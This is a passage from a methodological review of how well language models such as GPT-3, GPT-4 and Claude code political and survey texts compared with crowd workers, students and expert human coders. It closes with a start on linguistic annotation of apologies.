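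Different people coded different descriptions, so there was no fixed human coder to compare GPT-3 with. Rytting and colleagues instead computed the intraclass correlation (ICC) for the three human codes, then recomputed it with GPT-3 as a fourth coder. Adding GPT-3 raised the ICC a great deal for positivity and social groups and slightly for extremity and policy issues, but lowered it for personality traits.

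Adding any coder can raise this kind of ICC, so Rytting and colleagues also tried simulated coders in place of GPT-3. One marked every description as having the attribute, one marked none, one guessed at random, and one guessed at random but used each label as often as GPT-3 did. None raised the ICC by a similar amount, so GPT-3's labels reflected something that the human coders also saw.

Rytting and colleagues go further and conclude that GPT-3 achieved "human or better performance" on this task. The test can't quite support that conclusion, because a coder who is somewhat worse than the others can also raise the ICC. If any two of the three people correlate at 0.50, their average has a reliability of 0.75. Adding a fourth coder who correlates with each of them at only 0.40 would still raise the reliability, to about 0.77, while adding a random guesser would lower it to about 0.57. The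 simulated coders show that GPT-3 was much better than useless, but adding a fourth person would have been a fairer test of human-level performance.

The result for personality traits provides little evidence about GPT-3, because the human coders hardly agreed with each other and so gave it little to match. The correlations between coders were only 0.07 to 0.08 on this attribute, so even the average of three coders would have a reliability of about 0.2.

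### Policy topics in hearings and headlines

The next two tests used the topic system of the Comparative Agendas Project. For the first, Rytting and colleagues took 326 summaries of congressional hearings held between 1946 and 2010, about 16 for each of 21 major topics. They hired three coders and trained them with the codebook's instructions. GPT-3 received the same summaries with only the topic names and three labelled examples, one of which was the phrase "Railroad deregulation", labelled as transportation.

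For the second test, Rytting and colleagues took 560 front-page *New York Times* headlines, 20 for each of 28 categories. The original coders had also read the opening paragraphs, but the public data contain only the headlines. The researchers therefore hired four people to code the headlines alone, with the same information GPT-3 had.

| Match with the original label | Congressional hearings | *New York Times* headlines |
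|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60% | 55% |
| Hired coders | 63%, 66%, 55% | 57%, 59%, 51%, 45% |

Random guessing would match about 5% of the hearings and 4% of the headlines. With samples of this size, each figure has a margin of error of four or five points, so the exact ranking of GPT-3 and the hired coders isn't reliable. GPT-3 also agreed with the hired coders about as often as they agreed with each other. On the hearings, GPT-3 and the second human coder agreed more than any other pair, with 63% agreement and a kappa of 0.61.

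GPT-3 tended to do well on the topics that people found easy. In the hearings, international affairs was the only topic on which all three people did better than GPT-3. On the headlines, all four people did better on international affairs, government operations and death notices, while GPT-3 did better on the environment, health and labour.

These results show that GPT-3, with almost no guidance, could match briefly trained coders. But the hired coders set a low standard. The Policy Agendas Project trains its own coders until they match earlier ones on about 95% of major topics, while the three people who coded the hearings managed 55% to 66%. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because a sample with equal numbers from every topic probably contains more unusual cases than a normal batch of hearings. Still, a gap of 30 to 40 points is large, and the project probably would not have let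 any of them code its data.

Some of the shortfall may come from errors in the original labels. The public data give one code per hearing, which Rytting and colleagues treat as a single coder's work, and they acknowledge that the task has "no real ground truth". Label errors lower the scores of both people and models and tend to narrow the gap between good and mediocre coders, so a model can more easily look as good as a person.

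A different problem is that balanced sampling can make two coders look equal when they would perform very differently on a real archive. Suppose half of the topics are common and half are rare. One coder is right 80% of the time on the common topics and 40% on the rare ones, and another is the reverse. Both score 60% on a balanced sample, but if the common topics make up 90% of the archive, the first coder will get 76% of it right and the second 44%. International affairs and government operations, where people beat GPT-3, probably fill more of a front page than most other categories. GPT-3 might therefore have compared less well with people on an ordinary year of headlines.

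GPT-3 also probably wasn't applying the project's codebook, since its prompt contained none of the definitions. An experiment with different kinds of examples suggests that it wasn't learning the rules from the examples in its prompt either. Rytting and colleagues scored each candidate example by its margin, the probability GPT-3 gave to the correct label minus the highest probability it gave to any wrong one. They then compared typical examples, which had large positive margins, with ambiguous ones near zero and "tricky" ones that GPT-3 got badly wrong. All three kinds helped equally, although tricky examples should teach a coder the most about where one topic ends and another begins. Rytting and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have learned only the format of the task from the examples. If so, it learned what belongs under "Labor" or "Public Lands" during its original training.

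GPT-3 appealed to researchers because it could label every text with so little preparation. Rytting and colleagues point out that Sebők and Kacsuk's earlier system of trained classifiers reached an average F1 above 0.80 on these topics, but only after setting aside more than 40% of the texts as too difficult. When labelled data are plentiful, though, a trained model may still be the better choice. *Beyond Token Limits* (2025) reports that the best open model, fine-tuned for the task, had an edge over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in tests on the 21 topics in five languages.

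In more recent work with these topics, *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) used a language model to code speeches from European parliaments. The human coders of its test data got a description of every label and could answer "do not know" when a speech was impossibly hard to place, which kept such speeches out of the test. GPT-3, by contrast, had to choose a topic for every headline, however little the headline revealed.

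### Populism and intensively trained coders

The fourth dataset is the toughest comparison. In 2018, *The Guardian* invited its readers to take a survey on populism, and more than 20,000 people from over 100 countries did. One question asked who or what was responsible for a pressing political problem in their country. An answer counted as populist only if it referred to both a virtuous people and a malicious elite, so a complaint about corrupt politicians was not enough. Two coders practised on other texts, corrected their mistakes in repeated sessions, and then coded 4,000 answers. GPT-3 coded 1,300 of these, with four examples in its prompt.

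The ICC for the two people was 0.81, and it fell to 0.77 when Rytting and colleagues added GPT-3. They take this as evidence that GPT-3's codes are "generally comparable" to those of highly trained coders. The drop looks small, but both figures describe the reliability of an average, and adding a third coder should have raised it. If the two people's average has a reliability of 0.81, they correlate with each other at about 0.68. A third person who was equally good would have lifted the ICC to about 0.86. For it to fall to 0.77 instead, GPT-3's correlation with each of them must have been only about 0.45. (This assumes that all three coders' scores varied by about the same amount.)

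GPT-3 also matched the human codes less often than a simple classifier that looked only at which words an answer contained (79% against 86%). Rytting and colleagues trained the classifier on 3,000 coded answers, while GPT-3 needed only four examples, and they consider that saving worth the lower accuracy. That may be right for a small project, but if only one answer in five was populist, labelling every answer as not populist would have matched the human codes 80% of the time.

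### Advertisements, tweets and manifestos

In *How to train your stochastic parrot*, Ornstein, Blasingame and Truscott (2025) tested GPT-3 on tasks where researchers already used crowd workers or automated methods. They began in 2021 and registered their analysis plans in advance, so they couldn't keep adjusting the method until the results looked good. They also turned the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to each possible label into a continuous score, rather than keeping only the most likely label.

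One task was to measure the tone of 935 American political advertisements. An earlier team had spent $565.20 on crowd workers to compare pairs of advertisements. GPT-3 took less than a minute and cost $0.60, and its scores correlated with expert ratings as strongly as the crowd workers' did.

Some of the disagreements with the experts arose because the experts counted an advertisement as an attack only if it criticised a specific opponent. They had therefore classified some harshly worded advertisements about "typical Washington politicians" or "Republicans" as positive. Other advertisements required outside knowledge to understand. One showed Senator Susan Collins, who was running for re-election, promising years earlier to serve only two terms. Viewers who knew that she had broken the promise would recognise an attack, but that fact was not in the text.

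When researchers know what background a text leaves out, they can put it in the prompt. Ornstein and colleagues did this for 945 tweets, many of them sarcastic, about controversial Supreme Court decisions. A tweet that congratulated the court on how it had celebrated Pride Month looks positive unless the reader knows that the court had just ruled for a baker who refused to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Given a short description of the ruling and six labelled tweets, GPT-3 classified 88.4% of the tweets correctly as positive or negative. A model fine-tuned for the sentiment of tweets scored 64.3%, but some of GPT-3's lead came from the description of the ruling, which the other model didn't have.

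The manifesto task used 18,263 sentences from 18 British party manifestos published between 1987 and 2010. GPT-3 first classified each sentence as mainly about economic policy, social policy or neither. It then estimated the probabilities that each economic or social policy sentence was liberal, moderate or conservative. Ornstein and colleagues subtracted the liberal probability from the conservative one, so a sentence with 0.60 for conservative and 0.10 for liberal scored 0.50. They averaged these scores to place each manifesto on an economic scale and a social scale.

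GPT-3's results correlated with expert placements at 0.92 for economic policy and 0.80 for social policy. Both GPT-3 and the crowd workers were better at telling parties apart than at tracking differences between one party's manifestos. Crowd coding had cost about $3,226, and GPT-3 cost about $2.50.

These correlations are encouraging for placing whole manifestos on policy scales, but they don't show that GPT-3 coded individual sentences well. The manifestos average about 1,000 sentences each, so random coding errors largely cancel out. Correlations also don't reveal errors that push every manifesto in the same direction. With only 18 manifestos, the correlation of 0.80 for social policy has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.92.

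GPT-4 brought little or no improvement on any of these tasks and did slightly worse on the tweets. For more than 70% of the tweets, it gave a single label a probability above 99%, which left little information for a continuous score. Ornstein and colleagues attribute this to the extra training that turns a language model into a chat assistant, and advise researchers not to assume that the newest model is best.

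### What British voters call the most important issue

The British Election Study regularly asks people to name, in their own words, the single most important issue facing the country. Since 2014, human coders have labelled more than 657,000 of these answers. *Do AIs know what the most important issue is?* (Mellon, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could do this labelling, using the election study's 50 categories and a set of 13 broader ones.

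Mellon and colleagues couldn't get the older GPT-3 models to complete the task. Their prompt explained all the categories and asked for labels for a whole batch of answers at once, whereas Rytting and colleagues had GPT-3 predict one label at a time. They don't rule out that a different prompt would have worked. Of the 13 open-source models Mellon and colleagues considered, only Meta's Llama 2 could follow the instructions.

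They eventually tested six language models, three kinds of trained classifier and a second human coder, a team member who had an hour of training. The table shows how often each matched the original coder on the 50 categories. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 was the best of the language models on all three sets of answers.

| Answers tested | Second person | Claude 1.3 | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
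| All answers from three recent survey waves | 94.7% | 93.9% | 93.5% (1,000 training answers) |
| The same waves, with each distinct answer counted once | 86.6% | 81.0% | 74.3% (1,000 training answers) |
| Only answers that had never appeared in earlier waves | 88.6% | 80.9% | 77.8% (576,000 training answers) |

Much of the apparently human-level performance in the first row comes from repeated answers. The 81,266 answers in that test contained only 14,923 different texts, so a coder could score well by getting a few popular answers right. Even a classifier trained on 1,000 answers nearly matched Claude. On distinct answers, where unusual responses count for more, Claude was about six points behind the second human coder but well ahead of the classifier. It also did slightly better on new answers than a classifier trained on 576,000 old ones. A language model is therefore most useful for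 unusual answers, although it also falls furthest behind a person on them.

Broader categories closed most of the gap between Claude 1.3 and the second person. With 13 categories, Claude 1.3 agreed with the original coder on 97.5% of all answers, compared with 97.0% for the second person, and was only 1.6 points behind on distinct answers. The choice of model mattered more. Llama 2 agreed with the original coder on 80.3% of distinct answers with 13 categories, but on only about 50% with 50 categories.

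To help the models, Mellon and colleagues told them in the prompt about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which happened after most of them were trained. They also corrected near misses such as "covid" for "coronavirus", kept only the first label when a model gave several, and retried failed answers up to twice. They say the task may be a best case, because the issues that worry most voters are also the ones people write about most online.

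Open-ended answers are harder for language models to code when they need more interpretation. *An Empirical Investigation into the Utility of Large Language Models* used answers from a University of California, Berkeley study of social networks. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached 97% accuracy on straightforward questions and 88% to 91% on complex ones.

AI coding was less successful on a polling firm's question about what was going well in local public schools. Langer Research's *A Pilot Test of AI Coding of Open-Ended Survey Responses* compared an AI tool's codes with those of analysts, who hand-coded the answers into more than 40 categories. Some respondents described what was going badly instead, and the tool misclassified their answers. The British question about the most important issue had even more categories, so the number of categories can't be the whole explanation. An answer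 of "immigration" to that question needs no further interpretation, whereas a mention of teachers in the schools survey could be praise or a complaint.

### Coding open answers in 2026

Hudde and Taflinger (2026), in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, gave newer models a task closer to what qualitative researchers do. They asked 1,419 Americans aged 20 to 33 why they would or wouldn't date a supporter of the other party. The researchers read all the answers, which averaged 15 words, and developed a codebook with 15 codes in four groups (willing, unwilling, dependent on the situation, and other). They discussed their disagreements until they agreed on the code for every answer, and used these codes as the reference labels.

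Coders need to read answers carefully to apply the codebook. One respondent was happy to date a Republican and didn't care about parties, "as long as they have common sense". But the last phrase adds a condition, so the answer belongs with those that depend on the situation, under a code for non-political conditions. An answer can have several codes from the same group, and a coder gets credit only for giving exactly the right set.

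Two master's students and eight models coded all the answers using nearly identical instructions of about two pages. The students' kappas with the reference labels were 0.65 and 0.66, and their kappa with each other was 0.60. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.72 with the reference labels and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.71. GPT-5.2 also did significantly better than the students, while the smallest models from OpenAI and Mistral did considerably worse.

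This result is stronger than most of the GPT-3 comparisons because the students and the models used the same full codebook, and the students were the kind of coders researchers hire. The reference labels still reflect one team's judgement, and Hudde and Taflinger note that other researchers might have separated the codes differently. The models also did much better on the 56% of answers where both students had matched the reference label than on the rest.

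Adding 200 coded answers to the prompt improved every model except GPT-5 nano, the weakest. The improvement was largest on the answers that had divided the human coders, so the models apparently learned from the examples how the researchers handled borderline answers. GPT-3 had stopped improving after two or three examples in the tests by Rytting and colleagues. The students didn't get the 200 examples, so the models' larger lead over them in this version of the test isn't a fair comparison.

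Coding all 1,419 answers without the extra examples cost between $0.02 and $1.70, depending on the model. Adding the examples raised the cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from about $1.00 to $3.30. Hudde and Taflinger recommend including the examples by default, since researchers have to code a few hundred answers anyway to develop a codebook. They estimate that the savings are fairly small for surveys with fewer than 1,000 answers, because most of the work goes into writing the codebook and setting up the software.

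They also checked whether the choice of coder would have changed their findings. In the same survey, respondents had rated fictional dating profiles, some of which revealed the person's party. Respondents whose written answers were coded "unwilling" reacted strongly against profiles from the other party, those coded "dependent" reacted moderately, and those coded "willing" hardly reacted at all. The estimates were almost identical whether the codes came from the researchers, the students or any of the models.

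The analysis used only the four broad groups, so a model that confused two reasons for being unwilling would have made a coding error without affecting the estimates. Errors would matter much more in a study of one of the rarer codes. Only 2.9% of the answers, about 41 people, described dating across party lines as positive, so a handful of mistakes could noticeably change the results for that group.

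## ChatGPT and GPT-4 compared with crowd workers and trained coders

GPT-3 did about as well as people with little training and worse than highly trained people. ChatGPT (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023), both from OpenAI, were easier to use and usually better at coding. Researchers soon reported that they beat humans ranging from crowd workers paid a few cents per tweet to political scientists with doctorates. In most of these studies, a separate group of people wrote the reference labels. A model can't beat that group because every disagreement counts as the model's mistake.

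### ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk

Gilardi and colleagues had already coded thousands of texts for a study of content moderation, which is how sites such as Twitter decide which posts to allow. In spring 2023 they gave the same codebook, word for word, to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and to crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The prompt contained no labelled examples.

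The test used 6,183 texts: 2,382 tweets about content moderation from 2020 and 2021, 1,606 newspaper articles on the same subject, 1,856 tweets by members of the US Congress, and 339 tweets from January 2023. Gilardi and colleagues added the 2023 tweets in case ChatGPT had memorised the older ones. The simplest task was to decide whether a text was relevant, meaning that it discussed content moderation or, for the Congress tweets, politics. Other tasks were to assign the text to one of six topics, to identify the author's attitude to Section 230 (an American law that protects websites from liability for what users post), and to decide whether the text presented content moderation as a problem, a solution or neither. The hardest task was to choose among fourteen policy frames, such as health or fairness.

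The researchers did not test ChatGPT on coding the newspaper articles for topic, attitude or policy frame. They had tried to have people do this coding, but it hadn't worked, so they had no human labels to score ChatGPT against. The test therefore left out some of the material that people had found hardest.

Three political science students, trained for the job, provided the reference labels, with two coding each text. Two crowd workers also coded each text. The crowd workers all lived in the United States, had an approval rate above 90% and held "Master" status, which Amazon gives to workers with a good record. ChatGPT coded each text four times, twice at temperature 1 and twice at 0.2.

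ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers' on average, and each label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's. Its accuracy on the relevance task varied a lot, though:

| Texts | ChatGPT's accuracy on relevance |
|---|---|
| Tweets by members of Congress | 83% |
| Newspaper articles on content moderation | 81% |
| Tweets on content moderation, 2020–2021 | 70% |
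| Tweets on content moderation, January 2023 | 59% |

An accuracy of 59% is poor when there are only two labels to choose from. Gilardi and colleagues explain that ChatGPT misclassified tweets about the suspension of particular users because the prompt gave no examples of them. That would probably be easy to fix, but a researcher would not have noticed the problem without having people code some of the new tweets.

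The study attracted news coverage, and the Tech Workers Coalition's *Beware the Hype* (2023) carried a reply from Turkopticon, a group through which Mechanical Turk workers campaign for better conditions. The reply's full title includes the claim that ChatGPT "didn't replace human data annotators". This was true of the study itself, which needed trained annotators to measure ChatGPT's accuracy.

### How Gilardi and colleagues measured accuracy and agreement

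Gilardi and colleagues calculated accuracy only on texts to which both trained coders had given the same label. The coders agreed on 79% of texts on average, so this removed roughly a fifth of the material, presumably the most ambiguous. The crowd workers were scored on the same selection, so it doesn't cast doubt on ChatGPT's lead over them. But ChatGPT's accuracy isn't comparable with the trained coders' 79% agreement, which covers all the texts.

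Suppose two trained coders agree on 79% of texts in a yes-or-no task, and ChatGPT matches them on 80% of those. On the other 21%, any answer ChatGPT gives will match exactly one of the two coders, so its average agreement with a coder is 50%. Over all the texts, ChatGPT's average agreement with a coder is then 0.79 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.50 = 0.74. This is about five points lower than the coders' agreement with each other, even though ChatGPT's 80% accuracy on the texts they agreed on is slightly higher.

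The study's figures for "intercoder agreement" need even more care:

| Pair of coders | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two crowd workers | 56% |
| Two trained students | 79% |
| Two runs of ChatGPT at temperature 1 | 91% |
| Two runs of ChatGPT at temperature 0.2 | 97% |

The human agreement figures compare two different people, while ChatGPT's compare one model with itself. The human equivalent would be one student coding the same tweet twice after forgetting the first answer. A model can be very consistent and still disagree with people, as GPT-4 did in the 54-label test by Zhang and colleagues. In Gilardi and colleagues' data, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was only 0.36, so differences in one account for about 13% of the variation in the other. The paper's abstract reports that ChatGPT's agreement exceeded the trained annotators' on all tasks. This does not mean that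 ChatGPT coded better than they did, which the study could not have shown because it measured accuracy against their labels.

On tasks where the trained coders agreed less, ChatGPT tended to be less accurate, but the crowd workers' accuracy tended to fall further, so ChatGPT's lead over them grew. Gilardi and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be greatest on complex work. This is a good reason for a researcher to use ChatGPT instead of crowd workers, but a much weaker reason to replace two trained research assistants with it.

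### Guessing a politician's party from one tweet

Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, used the task of guessing a politician's party from a single tweet. Party is a matter of public record, so the experts' answers could be checked and a model could outscore them. The American test had 500 tweets from the two months before the 2020 election, half by Democrats and half by Republicans. Some attacked the other party or praised a leader, but others, such as birthday wishes to staff, gave almost no clue to the politician's party.

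Three researchers with PhDs in political science or related fields coded all 500 tweets, using the same instructions as GPT-4. Ten crowd workers also coded each tweet. Törnberg trained two classifiers on 10,000 other tweets: a simple one that counts words, and BERT, an older and much smaller language model.

| Coder | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.4% |
| Three experts, majority vote | 86.0% |
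| Ten crowd workers, most common answer | 85.4% |
| One expert, on average | 83.0% |
| BERT | 80.8% |
| One crowd worker, on average | 80.4% |
| Word-counting classifier | 79.2% |

GPT-4's lead over the experts is far too large to be due to chance. A single expert was only 2.6 points better than a single crowd worker, and ten crowd workers together did better than the average expert. Törnberg had screened the workers by mixing in control questions such as "If one thing is certain, I am a Democrat!" and rejecting all the answers of anyone who got one wrong. The meaning of "better than crowd workers" therefore depends on how a researcher selects the workers and whether the study scores one worker or the combined answer of several.

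Törnberg also read through the errors. Both trained classifiers misjudged a tweet that accused Mike Pence of holding a "superspreader event" in Wisconsin, although a Republican would hardly have written it. GPT-4 got such tweets right, and it never missed the party when the human coders agreed on the correct one. Sometimes it did better than the coders. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers thought a tweet about Down Syndrome Awareness Month came from a Democrat, probably because they associated Democrats with minority rights. GPT-4 correctly answered Republican and, when asked for a reason, mentioned the party's opposition to abortion. Törnberg warns that such explanations may be rationalisations after the fact, as many human explanations are.

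This is good evidence that GPT-4 can infer what a text leaves unsaid. It is weaker evidence about coding, because the task has no codebook. The right answer is the author's actual party, even if the tweet sounds like the other one, whereas a coder looking for populism has to decide whether the words meet a definition. Broad knowledge of who tends to write what helps in guessing a party, and GPT-4 was trained on far more political tweets than any political scientist has read. Its training data may even have included some of these tweets with their authors' names attached. Törnberg therefore ran a similar analysis on randomly selected users, whose party isn't public.

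The study also covered ten other countries, usually with tweets in the local language. GPT-4 was more accurate than both trained classifiers in every country, although the difference was not always statistically significant. All three did worst in Sweden, where politicians on Twitter rarely discuss politics. Törnberg writes in the abstract that GPT-4 also beat human coders "across all languages and country contexts", but he used human coders only for the American tweets.

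### Experts on familiar ground

*Large language models as a substitute for human experts in annotating political text* (Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg, 2024) compared GPT-4 with experts on more conventional coding tasks. In *AI-powered content analysis* (2025), Bachl lists this paper among the first tests of such tools and describes the results of those tests as "positive to enthusiastic".

Overos, Hlatky and colleagues (2024) were more reserved in *Coding with the machines*. They tested whether three models could extend an existing dataset of rare political events, using material beyond the public version so that no model could simply recall the published codes. Only GPT-4 came close to the trained expert coders in contexts that the human coders knew well. An expert who has spent years on one country's politics therefore sets a very demanding standard for texts about that country, but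 may be much easier to match on texts about another.

### Students and specialists reading Spanish news

*LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, by Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025), is useful because it had two groups of people answer the same questions. The texts were 210 Spanish newspaper articles, averaging about 500 words, on a 2012 programme to pay off town councils' debts to their suppliers. Coders had to list the municipalities in each article, count them, say whether the article criticised the municipal government, and identify the critic and the target.

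The last two questions require some knowledge of Spanish politics. An article may give only a critic's name, so the coder has to know which party the critic belongs to and whether that party runs the town. Coders also have to distinguish Barcelona's city government from the provincial administration.

The researchers wrote the reference labels themselves. One of them coded every article, a second author or a trained research assistant went through it again, and the others discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus. The comparison group was 146 students, aged 19 on average, at a leading Spanish university. Each coded three articles for course credit, and the researchers replaced anyone who failed an attention check.

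| Question | Agreement between two specialists | Agreement between two students |
|---|---|---|
| Does the article criticise the municipal government? | 91.4% | 58.1% |
| Who makes the criticism? | 84.3% | 36.7% |
| Who is the target? | 84.3% | 35.2% |

The specialists' figures may be slightly inflated, because the second reader saw the first reader's answers along with the article. Many articles also contained no criticism, which made the last two questions easy. When there was criticism, the specialists agreed on its source and target 72.7% of the time. The gap between the groups is still very large. Two students who each answered the first question correctly 70% of the time, and made their mistakes independently, would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of articles, which matches the observed rate.

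Bermejo and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all four did better than the students on every question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, though often only slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo. The more advanced models generally did better on difficult articles than the students did on easy ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced all 420 answers within minutes for a total of $2.28, while collecting the students' answers took about 98 days.

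The students did much better than chance, and the median student spent over 17 minutes on the three articles, so they weren't careless. Bermejo and colleagues also repeated the comparison with only the better half of the students. This favors the students, because it selects them partly for luck or easy articles. They matched GPT-3.5 and sometimes beat it, but the three stronger models still did better.

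The students had no feedback or discussion of hard cases, both of which coders at the Policy Agendas Project get as training before their labels count. Their accuracy rose from the first article to the second, apparently because they were learning, then fell on the third, perhaps because they were tired. The study shows that the models were better than intelligent beginners. On the first three questions, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the reference labels at least 70% of the time, which Bermejo and colleagues describe as approaching the specialists. The specialists' own agreement on those questions was between 82% and 91%, so the models had not yet matched them.

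Leading models also beat the students in Hudde and Taflinger's study of answers about dating. In both studies, the models performed between the students and the researchers who had designed the coding.

A detailed codebook isn't always enough for a model to code text well. In *ChatGPT's potential for quantitative content analysis*, Hohenwalde, Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues asked ChatGPT to find the people and organisations in German news articles and sort them into groups in society. The results were not acceptable when they gave it the codebook for human coders, but became acceptable when they first used software to find the names and then gave ChatGPT a prompt optimised for classifying them.

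### When a small trained classifier wins

Ross Deans Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues at Aarhus University came to a much more negative conclusion. They titled the 2023 version of their paper *Chatbots Are Not Reliable Text Annotators*. By February 2025 they had softened the title to *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators? Sometimes*, which describes the results better.

The study used tweets from about 360 American news organisations, 1,000 for each of two yes-or-no tasks. The first task was to decide whether a tweet was political. The second was to decide whether it contained an "exemplar", communication researchers' term for a person whom a journalist brings in to illustrate a story. The codebook defined this broadly enough to include someone merely commenting on an issue. Three trained students coded every tweet, and an expert settled their disagreements. The students' agreement (alpha)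 was 0.86 for political content and 0.84 for exemplars, so people found the two tasks about equally manageable.

GPT-4 matched the best classifier, DistilBERT, on political content but did not come close to it on exemplars. DistilBERT is a small language model that the researchers had trained on the human labels. With a generic prompt and no examples, GPT-4 found only about one in ten exemplars. Since 43% of the tweets contained an exemplar, a model that found a tenth of them and made no false alarms would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for answering "no" to everything. No other language model came close to DistilBERT on exemplars either.

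One explanation is that the human coders had a definition of "exemplar", while the models, at least with the generic prompt, had little more than the word itself. In everyday English an exemplar is someone to imitate, but here the term covers a passer-by whom a reporter quotes about petrol prices. However, prompts written specially for the task generally improved the results only slightly, so the missing definition can't fully explain them.

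DistilBERT also had the advantage of learning from the same coders whose labels it then had to predict. Törnberg objects to such comparisons because a trained classifier can learn the coders' mistakes and get credit for repeating them. The objection is fair, but a classifier can also learn the coders' legitimate conventions, which is useful to researchers who need them. For example, the Aarhus codebook classed international news as non-political because the project was about American politics.

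This may also explain why trained classifiers did worse than GPT-4 in Törnberg's study but better in this one. Knowing that a Republican wouldn't call a Trump rally a superspreader event takes knowledge of the world, which a classifier may not learn even from 10,000 labelled tweets. Recognising an exemplar depends on a specialised definition, which a classifier can learn quite well from a few hundred. Later work from Gilardi's own group also supports training. Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) found that fine-tuned open models could match or beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when the GPT models were given only instructions, although a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was better still.

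Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues conclude that researchers should generally label data by hand and train a classifier. Their evidence is thin for such a broad recommendation. They tested the language models on two tasks, with 200 English-language tweets per task from a single collection, and the newest OpenAI model was GPT-4. Their finding that GPT-4 can fail on a code that human coders agree on is more likely to last. A researcher who had checked GPT-4 on political content, and then assumed that it could also identify exemplars in the same tweets because humans coded both equally reliably, would have missed most of the exemplars. Puschmann and Meyer (2026), in *Gaging LLMs' strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis*, later compared five models with 36,320 human coding decisions and also found that task complexity was crucial.

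### Objections that don't depend on accuracy

Étienne Ollion and three colleagues were among the earliest sceptics. Their 2023 review of the first tests, subtitled *Mind the Hype!*, concluded that evidence about the models' effectiveness "remains partial". That was reasonable when the main evidence was a handful of studies, several of which used crowd workers as the human standard. The evidence has grown a great deal since, and much of it favours the models.

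Ollion, Shen and colleagues raise a different objection in *The dangers of using proprietary LLMs for research* (2024), one that better models would not resolve. A company may change or withdraw its model, and researchers who use the model have to send the company their texts. Sending texts to a company matters little for public tweets but a great deal for interviews with patients or refugees. Törnberg is far more enthusiastic about the technology, but he cites Ollion and colleagues when advising researchers to run a model on their own computers if their data are confidential or personal.

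In reply to the broader criticism, Törnberg argues that human coders are also subjective black boxes, and that social scientists learned to manage them with training, written procedures and reliability checks. The same approach could work for models, but it assumes that the model that passed the checks is the one that does the coding. Bermejo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on their articles in April 2024 and again in August 2025, and also had answers from October 2023. The labels differed more between these dates than between two runs in April 2024. Accuracy did not improve steadily with the updates, and it fell noticeably on the three questions about criticism. A team that had validated the early version of GPT-3.5 would have had to repeat the validation after the updates.

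### Coding restrictions on religion at Pew

Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, has tracked restrictions on religion since 2007 and now covers 198 countries and territories. Five trained coders spend about four months a year reading constitutions, government publications and reports by the United Nations and groups such as Human Rights Watch. They answer more than 30 questions about each country, such as whether its government harassed religious groups that year. Two people code each law, policy or event independently and then settle their differences.

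*Can AI Research Tools Help Code Data About Restrictions on Religion?* (Majumdar and Bestvater, 2026) describes two experiments with commercial AI tools in Pew's programme for coding religious restrictions. Coders in the studies above received a text and chose a label, whereas Pew's coders first have to find the relevant passages, which takes most of their time, and then decide how to classify and count what they found. Pew used the tools to search for and summarise information. It wanted to save time without lowering quality, so it used the programme's own published coding as the human standard.

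Between December 2024 and February 2025, Majumdar and Bestvater tested Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents a user uploads. They gave it the same 2021 sources the coders had used. They tested it on the entire codebook for Germany, Iceland, Jamaica, Nigeria and Singapore, and on selected questions for eight more countries, including counts of incidents in China and India. In July and August 2025, they tested Nexis+ AI, which searches a database of news articles, on some questions for eight countries. Pew's coders checked every citation either tool produced.

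Checking citations can show that a source doesn't support the tool's summary, but it can't reveal an incident the tool overlooked. Omissions matter because some of Pew's questions require counts, and a missed attack makes a country look more peaceful than it was. To find omissions, Pew had to compare the summaries with the earlier human coding. This works well for NotebookLM, which had the same documents as the coders. It works less well for the 2022 questions that Pew gave to Nexis+ AI, because the coders had used the standard reports while the tool searched the news. If an incident appears only in the summary or only in the human coding, it may have been missing from the sources used for the other. Two questions about COVID-19 restrictions in 2020 allow a fairer comparison because Pew's coders had also used news reports for those.

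## Linguistic annotation: speech acts, genre, grammar and discourse

Pew's coders had to find each incident in a document before they could classify it, and linguists often have to do the same within a single sentence. Whereas a political scientist gives a whole headline one topic, a linguist studying apologies marks which words express the apology, which give the reason and who is apologising to whom. Because the labels belong to stretches of text, or to relations between them, a coder can choose the wrong label, draw the boundary in the wrong place or miss the stretch altogether.

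The categories in linguistic annotation come from theories of language, and many have no everyday equivalent. Most readers could guess roughly what belongs under "health" in a topic codebook, but few could say whether a sentence contains a predicative complement. Linguists code many features of language, including dialect features and changes in word meaning (both tasks in *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*), and the difficulty varies widely. Language models have done very well when a particular word indicates the category, but results have been much more mixed when the coder has to infer what a speaker is doing or how two sentences are connected.

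### The parts of an apology

Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the potential of LLM-assisted annotation for corpus-based pragmatics and discourse analysis*, tested models on apologies in everyday British speech. From a large collection of recorded conversations they took 5,539 extracts containing the word "sorry", each about 20 words long. Their scheme treats an apology as a set of functional parts. GPT-4 divided up one speaker's apology like this:

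| Words | Tag |
|---|---|
| I | apologiser |
| 'm | (none) |
| very | intensifier |
| sorry | apologising |
| I had to bale | reason |

A fifth tag marks the person who receives the apology, such as "darling" in "sorry darling". The coder also has to decide whether there is an apology at all. "I'm very sorry to hear that" expresses sympathy, and "he said I'm sorry" reports somebody else's apology, so neither should get any tags.

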